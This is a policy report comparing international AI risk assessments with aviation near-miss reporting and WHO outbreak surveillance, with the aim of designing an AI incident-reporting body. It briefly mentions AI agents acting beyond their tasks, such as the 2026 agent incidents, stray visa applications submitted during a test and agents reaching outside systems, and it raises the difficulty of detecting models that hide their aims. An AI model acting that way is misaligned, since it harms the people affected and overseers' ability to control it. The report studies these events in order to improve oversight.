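Both AI reports describe an "evidence dilemma". According to Bengio and colleagues, a government that acts early may adopt rules that do not work or do harm, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The UN Panel puts more weight on the danger that clear evidence will come too late.

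Bengio and colleagues trace the dilemma to two causes: the science is too immature for anyone to reliably predict or explain what a model will do, and developers know things about their models that governments do not. Competition between companies and slow legislation make both worse.

Incident reporting could help a good deal with the second cause, because it would reveal facts that companies now keep in their files. It would help less with the first. If nobody has a reliable test for whether a model is hiding its aims, more reports will not provide one, although researchers might learn from a striking report what to look for. This is the best argument for keeping assessments even if a government had a perfect reporting system.

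Publishing faster would not end the dilemma either, because some evidence takes time to gather. One way to cope is to decide in advance what to do if certain evidence appears. Several developers have made such "if-then commitments". A developer might promise, for example, to strengthen security if a model can give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. Some developers applied the stronger safeguards in 2025 without waiting for proof. Governments could make similar plans, and an assessment body could tell them when the evidence had reached the agreed point. The UN Panel's mandate would not let it recommend where that point should be.

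### Carnegie's proposal and what the UN did instead

Pouget and colleagues drew on a workshop that Carnegie and the Oxford Martin School's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. They concluded that no single body could assess AI risk well, because the qualities of a good assessment conflict. Involving every government builds acceptance but slows the work. A broad scope gains the support of more countries but makes a report less coherent. Insisting on peer-reviewed research protects rigour but excludes the newest information, much of which belongs to companies.

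They therefore proposed two reports. The UN would run a process like the IPCC's, in which scientists and governments would spend several years assessing a wide range of AI's risks and benefits together. Another organisation would publish a report on the risks of advanced AI at least once a year. Independent scientists would control that report, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions it addressed. Possible hosts included the OECD, the International Science Council and a network of the AI safety institutes that some governments had set up. The two efforts could share advisers and hold joint events, but neither would have to wait for the other.

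Pouget and colleagues considered a third model, the UN committee that has long reviewed the effects of radiation. Governments supply it with data and comment on its drafts but do not approve them. The researchers thought this model would suit AI less well, because radiation science is fairly stable and the committee avoids questions of economic benefit. They warned that a purely scientific UN panel on AI might dilute the treatment of risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving governments.

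The UN chose something close to that third model. It created a panel of scientists and left policy to the Global Dialogue, after negotiations led by Costa Rica and Spain that Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) calls "arduous". The choice brought speed, and the Panel's warnings of possible catastrophe do not read as diluted. It is harder to say whether the choice reduced the Panel's legitimacy, since the United States objected to the UN's role in AI, and an IPCC-style process would have made that role larger.

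The yearly scientific report also continues, though without the permanent international host that Carnegie wanted. Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, still provide its secretariat. The world therefore has two AI assessments led by scientists, but no assessment that governments approve line by line.

Like Bengio, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir have roles in both. They sit on the UN Panel and were senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The Panel also cites the report on the evidence dilemma. Pouget and colleagues recommended sharing experts, but also warned the UN against relying too heavily on one report about advanced AI. If both bodies read the same studies and consult the same people, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

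### Incident reports and confidential data

Both bodies describe incident reporting favourably, but neither has formally called for it, since neither makes policy recommendations. Bengio and colleagues list it among the ways to manage AI risk and say that without more reporting and monitoring, it is hard to tell how well companies' current safety practices work. Several jurisdictions have begun to require reports, but Bengio and colleagues consider these rules too new to judge.

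The UN Panel's preliminary report presents incident reporting as one answer to the difficulty of measuring AI, and says that expanding incident databases would follow established practice in other high-consequence industries. When a reporter at the launch asked how to bring more urgency to the Global Dialogue, Ressa also named incident reporting, along with independent testing and national safety institutes. However, the report discusses incident reporting as part of tracking how systems behave after release. Reporting limited to behavior after release would miss internal use, including the tests that led to the 2026 agent incidents.

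Using confidential data would be a bigger change for both bodies. The 2024 interim version of the International AI Safety Report had no way to take in classified or company-owned data, and the 2026 edition still relies on published evidence. The UN Panel's task is to synthesise existing research, so it is unclear whether its members could use private records offered by a developer. Even if they could, readers would have to trust findings they could not check.

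Pouget and colleagues suggested that trusted intermediaries could pass information from companies to scientists. Developers would give an intermediary their test results, usage data and records of observed effects. The intermediary would remove sensitive details and combine data from different companies before sharing it. A national AI safety institute might do this, although companies may be more guarded with an institute that can also punish them. An incident body could also do it, by giving assessment authors totals and trends while keeping individual reports confidential.

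## Collecting accidents and near misses: the aviation system

For 50 years, aviation has kept individual reports confidential and published the lessons from them. No international office collects all of those reports. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes common rules, while each country investigates its own accidents and runs its own system for near misses. Most ICAO safety data comes from what countries submit under those rules.

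The rules are in annexes to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international civil aviation. Annex 13 covers accident investigation, and Annex 19 covers safety management, including the voluntary reporting systems that countries set up for less serious events.

### After an accident

On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. Under Annex 13, the country where an accident happens normally investigates it, so the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) led the investigation. The NTSB is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines and runs air traffic control. That independence mattered because the NTSB later put much of the blame on the FAA.

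The investigating country first notifies other countries entitled to take part, such as the one where the aircraft was designed. *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), a chart by the pilots' federation IFALPA, shows that each may appoint a representative and advisers. Within 30 days, the investigating country must send ICAO a preliminary report, unless it has already sent a standard data report. According to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the country may keep this preliminary report confidential.

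ICAO enters the reports it receives in a database called ADREP (Accident/Incident Data Reporting). Countries must report every accident to an aircraft with a maximum take-off weight above 2,250 kilograms, which leaves out most small private planes. ICAO also collects reports of incidents it considers important for safety, as SKYbrary's *ICAO ADREP* (2026) explains.

The investigators then work out the causes and send a draft report to the other countries involved for comment. They should publish the final report within 12 months if they can. Otherwise, they should publish an interim statement on each anniversary of the accident.

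Six weeks after the Washington collision, without waiting for its final report, the NTSB urged the FAA to close part of the helicopter route whenever airliners were using certain runways. It held three days of hearings that summer and agreed on the causes on 27 January 2026. *The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (Homendy, 2026), the board chair's testimony to the US Senate, gave 17 February as the expected publication date, less than three weeks past the 12-month mark. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the investigation's 50 new recommendations, 33 of them for the FAA, but the board cannot force anyone to carry them out.

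IATA, the airlines' trade association, found that 43% of investigations into accidents between 2018 and 2023 had not produced a published final report, according to Oman Observer's *IATA calls for timely accident reports to boost aviation safety*. Some delays have good reasons. After an Air France jet crashed in the South Atlantic in 2009, searchers needed nearly two years to find the wreckage, and investigators published three preliminary reports before they finished in 2012. But without any final report, ADREP may record that an aircraft crashed while airlines elsewhere never learn why. ICAO cannot fine a country that misses the deadline. An international AI body that relied on national investigations would probably face the same problem, and it would start with far fewer trained investigators.

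### After a near miss

Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former UN official, once flew through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy California airport. Another radio call had blocked part of the controller's instruction to "remain clear", and Accascina understood it as "you are cleared". There was no accident, but another pilot could make the same mistake with another aircraft in the way. As CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* recounts, Accascina reported the event to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs.

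According to NASA ASRS's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read such a report within five working days. The analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, decide how urgent it is and how much further work it deserves. If several people have reported the same event, the analysts combine their reports into one record so that one event does not look like several. They may call the reporter to clear up a detail.

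The analysts then remove everything that could identify the people involved. The reporter's name is on a strip at the top of the form. NASA stamps the strip with the date and sends it back as proof of filing, without keeping a copy. It also destroys the original report. The anonymized version goes into a public database if the analysts have selected it for full analysis.

This protects the reporter but weakens the evidence. Nobody can ask a pilot a new question years later, and NASA does not verify what reporters write, as NASA ASRS's *ASRS Database Online* states. ASRS is therefore better for identifying hazards that someone else can check than for establishing exactly what happened on a particular flight.

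When a report describes a continuing hazard, ASRS analysts send an alert to whoever can fix it. One alert in 2023 concerned a point where aircraft circle while they wait for clearance. An FAA office confirmed that the pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the circling pattern, and it expected to have the charts corrected by early October. ASRS could not have ordered the correction because it has no authority over the FAA, airlines or airports.

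Most reports do not lead to an alert. ASRS received 8,846 reports in February 2026 and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 246 reports. More than half of the reports came from airline and air taxi pilots, and 3% came from air traffic controllers. ASRS now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, up from about 400 in its first years, and has received more than 2.3 million since April 1976, according to NASA ASRS's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). An AI body with a similarly low reporting threshold would need enough expert staff to read hundreds of reports for each one that needed urgent action.

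### What a pilot gets for reporting

The FAA created the programme in 1975 and decided that people would report more freely to NASA, which cannot punish them. The FAA funds the programme and promises not to ask NASA for reports or use them to enforce its rules.

It also offers something to a pilot whose mistake it discovers by other means, such as radar. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a civil penalty (a fine) or suspend the pilot's licence. Under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the person must meet four conditions:

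- The violation was inadvertent, not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or conduct showing that the person is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the five years before the event.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

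Confidentiality has limits too. NASA passes reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, without removing the names. The FAA's guidance says that NASA has never breached the confidentiality of any other report.

The 10-day deadline encourages pilots to report before they know whether anyone noticed. A pilot who has strayed into the wrong airspace can hope nobody saw, or file a form that takes little effort and may save their licence. This protection is valuable only because the FAA can detect violations and penalise them, so pilots would have less reason to report if it rarely caught anyone.

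ASRS is one of several such arrangements. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts at least eight voluntary FAA programmes for different groups of workers. Airlines can also collect data from their flight recorders under an approved programme, and a U.S. Department of Transportation rule bars the FAA from using those data against an airline or its staff, except in cases of criminal or deliberate acts. This gives airlines a reason to look for problems that pilots didn't notice or chose not to report.

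### The near miss before TWA 514

ASRS exists because one airline's warning did not reach another airline. On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles Airport, outside Washington, in cloud. FAA's *Boeing 727-231* describes how the crew misunderstood the controller's clearance, descended to 1,800 feet too early and hit a mountain. All 92 people on board died.

Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling other airlines. The lesson stayed inside one organisation, much as the lesson of the stuck valve at Davis-Besse did before Three Mile Island.

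Six weeks might have been enough time to act on a warning. ASRS analysts now screen reports within five working days, which would have left about five weeks to alert TWA's pilots or have the FAA clarify the instructions. But it is easy to pick out the crucial near miss after a crash, and we cannot tell from a single case how often reports prevent crashes. NASA concedes that nobody can know how many accidents ASRS has prevented, but it credits the programme with contributing to several safety measures, including the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which limits distractions at critical stages of flight. NASA is judging its own programme, though its examples are specific.

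### Denmark's change of law

Denmark provides better evidence about what makes people report. In 1997, freedom-of-information law forced its aviation authority to reveal the contents of safety reports. Airlines complained, and the country's accident investigators stopped giving the authority additional information. According to *Learning from Incidents* (Christensen, 2007), a presentation by one of the authority's directors, the authority received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996.

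Parliament changed the law unanimously in 2001. The new system made reporting compulsory, but it also barred the authorities from disclosing reports or prosecuting people on the basis of what they had reported. This protection applied only if a person reported within 72 hours, and it did not cover accidents, deliberate sabotage or negligence caused by drugs or alcohol.

Reports from air traffic controllers rose from 15 in the year before the change to 980 in the first year after it, according to GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists. This increase probably overstates the effect. The group also says that reports of aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow rose from 15 to between 40 and 50, so reports of the kind controllers had already been making roughly tripled. Most of the other reports seem to have described kinds of events that controllers had not reported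 before.

Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), presented to an ICAO conference, describes a rise of more than 75% in pilots' reports. The increase lasted, with the Danish authority receiving 3,617 reports of all kinds in 2002 and an average of about 3,700 a year up to early 2007.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to the promise not to punish people, because Denmark introduced the duty to report and the new confidentiality rules at the same time. Air traffic managers also briefed controllers on the system and told people who filed reports what came of them. The fall after 1997 is clearer evidence that confidentiality matters, because Christensen describes no other change in the rules at that time. An AI reporting law that promised immunity but left reports open to freedom-of-information requests could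 lose much of the benefit.

The Danish authority also used the reports, which showed that aircraft were often entering runways without permission, to begin a campaign against the problem in autumn 2002. Further analysis traced it mainly to leisure flying at a single airport with a complicated layout. Among private aircraft, reported cases rose from 23 in 2002 to 52 in 2003, then fell to 9 in 2006. The total number of reports held up, so pilots had probably not just stopped reporting, but the figures cannot prove that the campaign caused the improvement.

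### The warnings before the Washington collision

The Washington collision is the strongest evidence that a good reporting system is not enough. Citing the NTSB's early analysis, Michigan Public (2025) reported 15,214 "close-proximity events" between commercial aircraft and helicopters near Reagan National from October 2021 to December 2024. There were 944,179 commercial flight operations in that period, or about 62 for every event. In 85 cases, roughly one every two weeks, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and close in height.

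Price (2026), head of the NTSB's safety data group, says in the presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that early and later estimates of the number of close encounters conflicted. The NTSB has since asked the FAA to adopt an objective definition of a close encounter and put the cases in a public database. Until the FAA does so, the figure of 15,214 is better read as evidence that close encounters were common than as an exact count.

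A local working group had also recommended moving or removing the helicopter route after an airliner came within 200 feet of a helicopter and had to abandon its landing, but the FAA did neither, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *NTSB Unveils Findings, Probable Cause and Recommendations from DCA Mid-air Collision Investigation*. The route left at most 75 feet between a helicopter and an airliner landing above it. The collision happened at about 278 feet, above the route's 200-foot limit. CBS News reported that one helicopter in ten had flown above that limit in the year before the collision.

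Homendy asked how officials could "not find this out until after an accident". They missed it partly because the data were scattered. The first close-encounter figures came from a voluntary programme in which the FAA and airlines share safety information, but the Army took little part in safety reporting and did not routinely monitor flight data from its helicopters near major airports, as NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* explains. FedScoop quotes the final report as finding that limited access to and use of the data made hazards harder to identify.

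The FAA had both figures and a specific recommendation, so the scattering of data does not fully excuse it. The NTSB named the FAA's failure to review the data and act on earlier recommendations among the probable causes. By the measures of early warning used for AI, the system identified the right danger with more than three years of lead time, but nobody with the power to move the route did so.

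AVweb's *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* quotes a March report in which the US Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA "lacks an integrated approach" to analysing data on aircraft, vehicles or people on runways where they should not be. Staff used the data mostly to study individual airports, and gaps in the information on causes made wider analysis difficult.

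An AI body could collect thousands of near misses and fail in the same way. It needs analysts who look for patterns across companies, and it needs to know in advance which developer or government must respond to each kind of alert. If the recipient does nothing, the body should at least be able to make that public.

### What aviation has that AI lacks

The aviation industry can compare accidents from one year to the next because it counts flights. Airlines had 51 accidents in 2025, 16% more than the five-year average of 44. But they also flew more, so the accident rate was 1.32 per million flights, only 4% above the average of 1.27, according to IATA figures in InTravel Report (2026). ASRS reports fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, so the drop doesn't show that each flight became much safer.

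AI has no comparable unit. A chatbot's answer to one question and an agent's work over several days both count as one use of a model, but the agent has far more chances to do harm. Hours of agent activity with internet access might be a better measure for some dangers, and the number of test runs for others. Developers could probably calculate these figures from their own logs, but they have not agreed on which to use, and an outside body would need access to check them. Anthropic's 20 stray visa applications would be a much higher rate if the model had run the test a hundred times than if it had run it a million times.

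Aviation also has ways to detect events without relying on people to report them. Radar tracks aircraft, flight recorders survive most crashes, and a missing airliner is impossible to hide. These sources let investigators check what people report, and they make it risky for a pilot to keep quiet. Voluntary reporting has worked less well in healthcare. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that it missed incidents there and produced data that analysts could not compare.

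A developer's logs can record an AI agent's actions in great detail, much as a flight recorder does for a plane, but the developer controls them and who sees them. AI has nothing like radar, which lets others track a plane independently. A reader commenting on Accascina's article argues that a body that depends on AI companies to volunteer evidence lacks the leverage that aviation authorities have. Outsiders may notice when an agent reaches another organisation's systems, but to track incidents in internal use, an AI body would need a right to inspect logs or some other independent check.

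Airlines also have reason to cooperate because a crash at one airline hurts them all. Frightened passengers may avoid flying altogether, and a fault in one airline's aircraft may exist at every other airline that flies the same model. This common interest helps a reporting system work but is not enough to create one. United did not share the near miss that preceded TWA 514 until there was a channel for doing so.

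AI developers share this interest only in part. A catastrophe could bring strict regulation or a loss of public trust for all of them, so each has a stake in the others' safety. After a smaller incident, though, customers can switch to a competitor. A full account of what went wrong might also reveal how a developer trains or protects its models, whereas airlines seldom compete over how to avoid flying into mountains.

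The last difference is what a regulator can offer. A pilot needs a licence to work, and the FAA can agree not to suspend it. AI engineers need no licence, and in many countries developers face no penalty for a near miss, so a promise of immunity may mean little to them unless governments also have rules to enforce.

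## Detecting outbreaks and verifying reports: the disease surveillance system

The World Health Organization (WHO) relies on governments to meet their legal duty to report dangerous events, and on its own staff to search the news and other open sources for events that governments have not reported. It has no instrument that detects outbreaks directly, and it cannot fine a government for hiding one. The International Health Regulations (2005), which bind 197 states, set the rules for both reporting and searching. WHO's members rewrote the regulations after the SARS outbreak of 2003, when China took about three months to tell WHO about a new and deadly form of pneumonia.

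### What governments must report

Each government keeps an office, called a National Focal Point, that WHO can reach at any hour. When officials learn of a worrying event, they assess it with the decision tool in Annex 2 of the regulations. Under the current text, in the World Health Assembly's *Strengthening preparedness for and response to public health emergencies through targeted amendments* (2024), governments must report even a single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or a new subtype of human influenza. For other events, officials ask four questions:

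- Is the public health impact of the event serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours. Near misses can qualify, because the regulations define an event to include "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease".

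The 24 hours run from the officials' assessment, not from the start of the outbreak. National authorities should be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a government that follows the rules could still take about three days to pass one to WHO. Officials who know too little to answer the questions should consult WHO anyway.

Governments must also, as far as practicable, tell WHO within 24 hours when they find evidence of a danger abroad, such as an infected traveller from a country that has reported nothing. An AI body could copy this rule. If an AI agent reached computers in another country, that country could then report the event even if the developer's government did not.

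### What WHO can do without a notification

WHO may also act on unofficial sources, such as a newspaper article or a message from a doctor. It must first ask the government concerned to verify the information, and the government has 24 hours to reply with what it knows. WHO then offers to help assess the danger. If the government declines and the risk is large enough, WHO should share the information it has with other governments, so a government that stays silent can delay a warning but cannot prevent it.

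WHO may keep an unofficial source confidential only where this is "duly justified", but an AI body that wanted reports from developers' employees would probably need to keep their names secret unless they agreed to release them.

WHO's highest level of alert was, until recently, the "public health emergency of international concern". The Director-General consults the affected government before declaring one. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the Director-General takes the question to a committee of outside experts and then decides. A declaration allows WHO to issue recommendations on matters such as travel and quarantine. The recommendations do not bind governments, and they expire after three months unless WHO extends them.

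Amendments to the regulations have been in force since 19 September 2025, according to WHO. They add a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", and require each government to name an authority to coordinate its work under the regulations. Officials must now also apply the four questions to clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause, a description that would have fitted the first COVID-19 patients.

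Governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" below the level of an emergency. A new committee of member states will discuss how countries apply the regulations but cannot impose penalties. Eleven states, including the United States, rejected the amendments, seven of them because their parliaments had to approve the changes first.

### One outbreak and the four questions

In 2026 a hantavirus spread among passengers and crew of the cruise ship *Hondius*. WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* (2026) reported 13 cases, including three deaths, by late June. An official could have applied the decision tool as follows.

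The impact is serious even with only thirteen cases. Under Annex 2, officials consider how deadly a disease is, and an event can pose a significant risk when few people have fallen ill. The outbreak is also unusual, because investigators had not worked out where in South America the first patient caught the virus, and Annex 2 lists an unknown source as an example of an unusual event.

After two yes answers, the official can stop and notify WHO. The answers to the other questions also support notification. People who might have caught the virus had travelled through Saint Helena, South Africa and Tenerife, so there was a risk of international spread. To judge the risk of travel and trade restrictions, officials using Annex 2 consider whether foreign officials or international media have asked for more information. A deadly outbreak on a cruise ship would almost certainly prompt such requests.

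A threshold based on the number of deaths might have missed this outbreak at the start. The four questions catch it because they also cover what could happen next.

### How consistently officials apply the questions

The *Hondius* is an easy case. *Should this event be notified to the World Health Organization?*, by Haustein, Hollmeyer and colleagues, examines how officials handle harder ones. The researchers sent ten invented events to 193 national offices, and 142 replied between November 2009 and January 2010. Seven international experts judged the same events, and an answer counted as correct if at least five of them gave it.

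The offices were good at recognising the five events that the experts would report, with a median of 82% of offices agreeing with the experts. For the four events that the experts would not report, the median was 51%, little better than chance. The experts disagreed among themselves about the tenth event, an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, which rarely infects people.

Two yes answers are enough to require a report, but about 64% of offices broke this rule at least once, usually by deciding not to report. Much of the disagreement was over the risk of international spread, which the regulations do not define precisely. The survey may overstate how readily offices report, because people who know that researchers are watching may prefer to look cautious. In a real outbreak, an official might also face pressure from a minister not to report.

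*Validity of International Health Regulations in Reporting Emerging Infectious Diseases* (Edelstein, Heymann and colleagues, 2012) tested the tool on 175 real events. An investigator applied the four questions using only what people knew at the time, and three experts judged with hindsight which events had been of international concern. The experts chose 46, and the tool flagged 44 of them. It also flagged 80 of the other 129, so only about a third of its alarms were justified.

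Both research teams consider false alarms acceptable while governments send few reports, since missing a dangerous outbreak is worse than checking a harmless one. Haustein and colleagues add that broad criteria can cover threats nobody has foreseen. An AI body might receive far more reports, which would make false alarms a bigger problem.

The larger problem is that WHO often does not hear from governments first. Haustein and colleagues cite a WHO audit from that period that found the national offices were "not yet a major source of early information". They suspect the causes were weak surveillance, poor communication within countries, and political and economic worries. A decade later, *A survey of International Health Regulations National Focal Points experiences* reached 121 national offices. Most knew how to notify WHO but had trouble getting information or cooperation from important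 ministries. An AI body that received reports through governments could have the same difficulty if, say, a security agency knew about an incident and did not tell the office responsible for reporting it.

### From news article to confirmed outbreak

WHO makes up for some of the missing reports with *event-based surveillance*: looking for signs of individual outbreaks in any source that might mention them. *Global Capacity for Emerging Infectious Disease Detection, 1996–2014* (Kluberg, Mekaru and colleagues, 2016) describes three such systems. Experts run ProMED, which distributes reports from local observers, news media and officials. Canada's public health agency runs the Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN), which sorts online news in nine languages. HealthMap is largely automated and covers 15 languages.

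WHO's main tool is now Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), which dates from 2017. It gathers material from more than 13,000 sources, according to *The World Health Organization’s public health intelligence activities during the COVID-19 pandemic*. More than 110 countries also use it, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*.

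*Global public health intelligence* (Hamblion, Saad and colleagues, 2023), written by WHO staff, uses an invented example to explain how they work. An analyst using EIOS finds a news article about unexpected deaths in one province, where patients have fever, vomiting and diarrhoea. The analyst compares it with other reports and past records, and learns that cholera is rare in that province and that an unusually large share of patients have died. WHO's cholera specialists agree that the report deserves attention, so WHO's country office asks the health ministry about it.

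The ministry confirms the outbreak the next day. WHO staff then spend two or three days on a detailed risk assessment and decide to alert all governments through a closed website. They can also inform the public through a bulletin called *Disease Outbreak News*. If the first article had been less convincing, the analysts might have dropped it or spent a week or two watching for further reports.

The filtering is severe. A presentation by WHO from 2025 gives monthly figures, and the last column of the table multiplies them by 12.

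| Stage | Per month | Per year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces of information collected | 9 million | 108 million |
| Signals scanned | 60,000 | 720,000 |
| Relevant signals identified | About 1,000 | About 12,000 |
| Events highlighted | 40 | 480 |
| New events verified | 35 | 420 |

WHO therefore verifies about one new event for every 257,000 pieces of information. In one week of June 2026, it screened 666,000 "raw signals", chose 36 for detailed assessment and verified four new events. It seems to have changed what it counts as a signal, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. Neither set measures how many real outbreaks the analysts discarded.

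Software does most of the early filtering, so a small team can cover the world. NASA's aviation analysts, by contrast, screen more than 10,000 reports a month themselves. An AI body could probably build similar filtering software quickly, and the AI incident databases that rely on news coverage already work in a comparable way. The body would find it much harder to copy WHO's presence in 147 countries and territories, where staff can ask the health ministry whether a story is true.

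### How long outbreaks take to come to light

Chan and colleagues (2010) measured the speed of the whole system using outbreaks that WHO had reported between 1996 and 2009. The median delay was 23 days until an outbreak was discovered and 32 days until it became public. Kluberg and colleagues used the same method and extended the record to 2014, for a total of 347 outbreaks. They measured each delay from the first patient's symptoms or first visit to a doctor.

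| Milestone | Median days from the start of the outbreak |
|---|---|
| Someone discovers the outbreak | 20 |
| Someone announces it publicly | 32 |
| A laboratory confirms the cause | 36 |
| WHO publishes a report | 49 |

Outbreaks took a median of 27 days to discover in Africa but only five in the Western Pacific, which includes China, Japan and Australia. They took 43 days to announce in Africa and 19 in the Western Pacific.

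The legal deadlines cover only a small part of these delays. A government that takes three days to assess and report an outbreak is following the rules, but the disease may already have been spreading unnoticed for weeks. Reporting deadlines for AI developers would have the same weakness. If a developer needs three weeks to find an intrusion in its own logs, a 24-hour deadline will not produce an early warning.

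The delay before outbreaks were discovered fell by an average of 5.5% a year over the whole period, but it is less clear that the regulations caused this. Kluberg and colleagues found faster discovery after the regulations took effect in June 2007, but when they tried other dividing dates, the improvement was largest around June 2005, two years earlier. The spread of the internet or the shock of SARS could explain that. The delay before a public announcement did not change significantly after 2007, perhaps because an announcement also depends on whether officials are willing to make one.

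These studies probably make the system look better than it is, because the researchers chose outbreaks from WHO's own bulletins and so missed any that WHO never reported.

More recent work suggests that open sources can still reveal outbreaks weeks before official channels do. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how South Korea's disease control agency used EIOS from June to October 2023. Its staff identified 425 events from 99,945 articles. They found eight of these an average of 20 days before WHO listed them (range 5 to 41 days). The sample is small, and the average excludes the outbreaks that WHO listed first.

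WHO now encourages countries to meet a "7-1-7" target of detecting an outbreak within seven days, notifying the health authorities within one more day and starting a response within another seven. Talwar and Kirk (2026), in *Description of events reported to the Australian National Focal Point, 2014–2023*, examined 951 events but could not test Australia against the target, because its system did not consistently record when events began, when they were detected or when the response started. They also could not tell which events the National Focal Point had passed to WHO. An AI body could easily avoid this problem by putting separate boxes on its form for the dates when an event began, when the developer noticed it and when the developer reported it.

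### The first days of COVID-19

At the end of 2019, open sources and official channels carried news of the same outbreak within days of each other.

| Date in China | Open sources | Official channels |
|---|---|---|
| 30 December 2019 | Wuhan health officials' internal notices about an unexplained pneumonia leak onto social media | |
| 31 December | ProMED publishes a request for information about the outbreak, which EIOS picks up | Wuhan's health commission announces 27 cases on its website, where WHO's China office finds the notice |
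| 1 January 2020 | | WHO asks China to verify the reports |
| 3 January | | China gives WHO information about 44 cases |
| 5 January | | WHO alerts all governments and publishes its first bulletin |

WHO learned of the outbreak without a notification from China's government. It could ask China about it on 1 January because the regulations let it act on unofficial reports it had read. China replied two days later, after the 24-hour deadline. Under the rules that applied during SARS, WHO would have had a weaker basis for asking. A body that may use unofficial sources depends less on whoever is supposed to report, and a government that knows the news will get out has less reason to hide it.

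But the advantage was only a few days. The first known patients had fallen ill by the middle of December, and neither ProMED nor EIOS could find an outbreak that nobody had yet written about. Open sources also could not establish whether the virus was spreading between people, which was the most important question. Doctors and investigators in Wuhan had the evidence, but Chinese officials did not publicly confirm this spread until 20 January. WHO's expert committee met later that week and was divided over whether to declare an emergency, and the Director-General declared one only on 30 January.

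For AI, the right to use unofficial sources would help most with incidents that reach outsiders, such as Hugging Face or the UN's trade agency, and less with incidents that happen while a developer is using its own systems internally. An epidemic eventually fills hospitals whether or not officials admit to it, but a developer can keep its logs private indefinitely. Employees may be the only unofficial source for these internal incidents, which is another reason to keep their names confidential.

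### What southern Africa got for reporting Omicron

On 24 November 2021, South Africa told WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus with an unusual number of mutations. Scientists there and in Botswana had found it in samples collected only that month. The next day Britain announced that it would suspend flights from six southern African countries. On 26 November WHO named the variant Omicron and classed it as a variant of concern. The United States and the members of the European Union also restricted travel from the region within days, although WHO advised against such bans and some of the countries affected had not reported any cases.

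The variant had already left the region. Dutch laboratories later found it in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, before South Africa reported it. The bans may have slowed its arrival elsewhere, but they applied to the countries that had looked for it. South Africa's government complained that the world was punishing it for its skill at genetic sequencing.

The regulations offered little protection. They aim to avoid unnecessary interference with travel and trade, but they let governments impose stricter measures than WHO recommends. The recent negotiations included proposals to limit that freedom, but the only change that survived gives the Director-General a role in helping the governments concerned talk to each other. The decision tool makes reporting look even less attractive to a cautious official. One of its four questions is whether the event could lead to travel or trade restrictions,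 so a government may have to report an outbreak partly because reporting it could damage its economy.

Punishing those who report will probably reduce later reporting, but Omicron does not prove it. Scientists in South Africa and Botswana still reported new forms of the variant in April 2022. If another government saw what happened and decided not to report an outbreak, there would be no record of that decision to count. Danish aviation provides better evidence, since reports fell by half after a law made them public. Haustein and colleagues also note that political and economic considerations were already known obstacles to reporting under the older health regulations.

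An AI body could run into this problem after its first serious report. If a government disclosed that one of its developers had lost control of an agent, other governments might ban that developer's models but not those of a competitor that had disclosed nothing. Some restrictions might be justified, because the reported model could be dangerous. But governments could agree in advance to base restrictions on evidence of danger and to apply the same test to similar models from other developers.

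## Tracking AI incidents from public sources

When WHO's analysts find a worrying news article, they ask the government concerned whether it is true. Four public collections also gather news about AI incidents: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the AIAAIC Repository, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) and the MIT AI Incident Tracker. However, none can require a developer or a government to confirm anything.

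### How an event becomes an entry

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. Most submissions are news articles, and human editors decide whether each one describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, of which 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit what they happen to read. In May 2024, four named people accounted for about half of the incidents (Agarwal and Nene, 2025, *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*). Because so few people submit most of the reports, the number of recorded incidents could fall if one of them lost interest.

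AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) also accepts submissions from anyone and reviews them before publication. It records the country and industry of each incident. When Agarwal and Nene compared the two, the AIID recorded neither, but it did record who was harmed, which AIAAIC did not.

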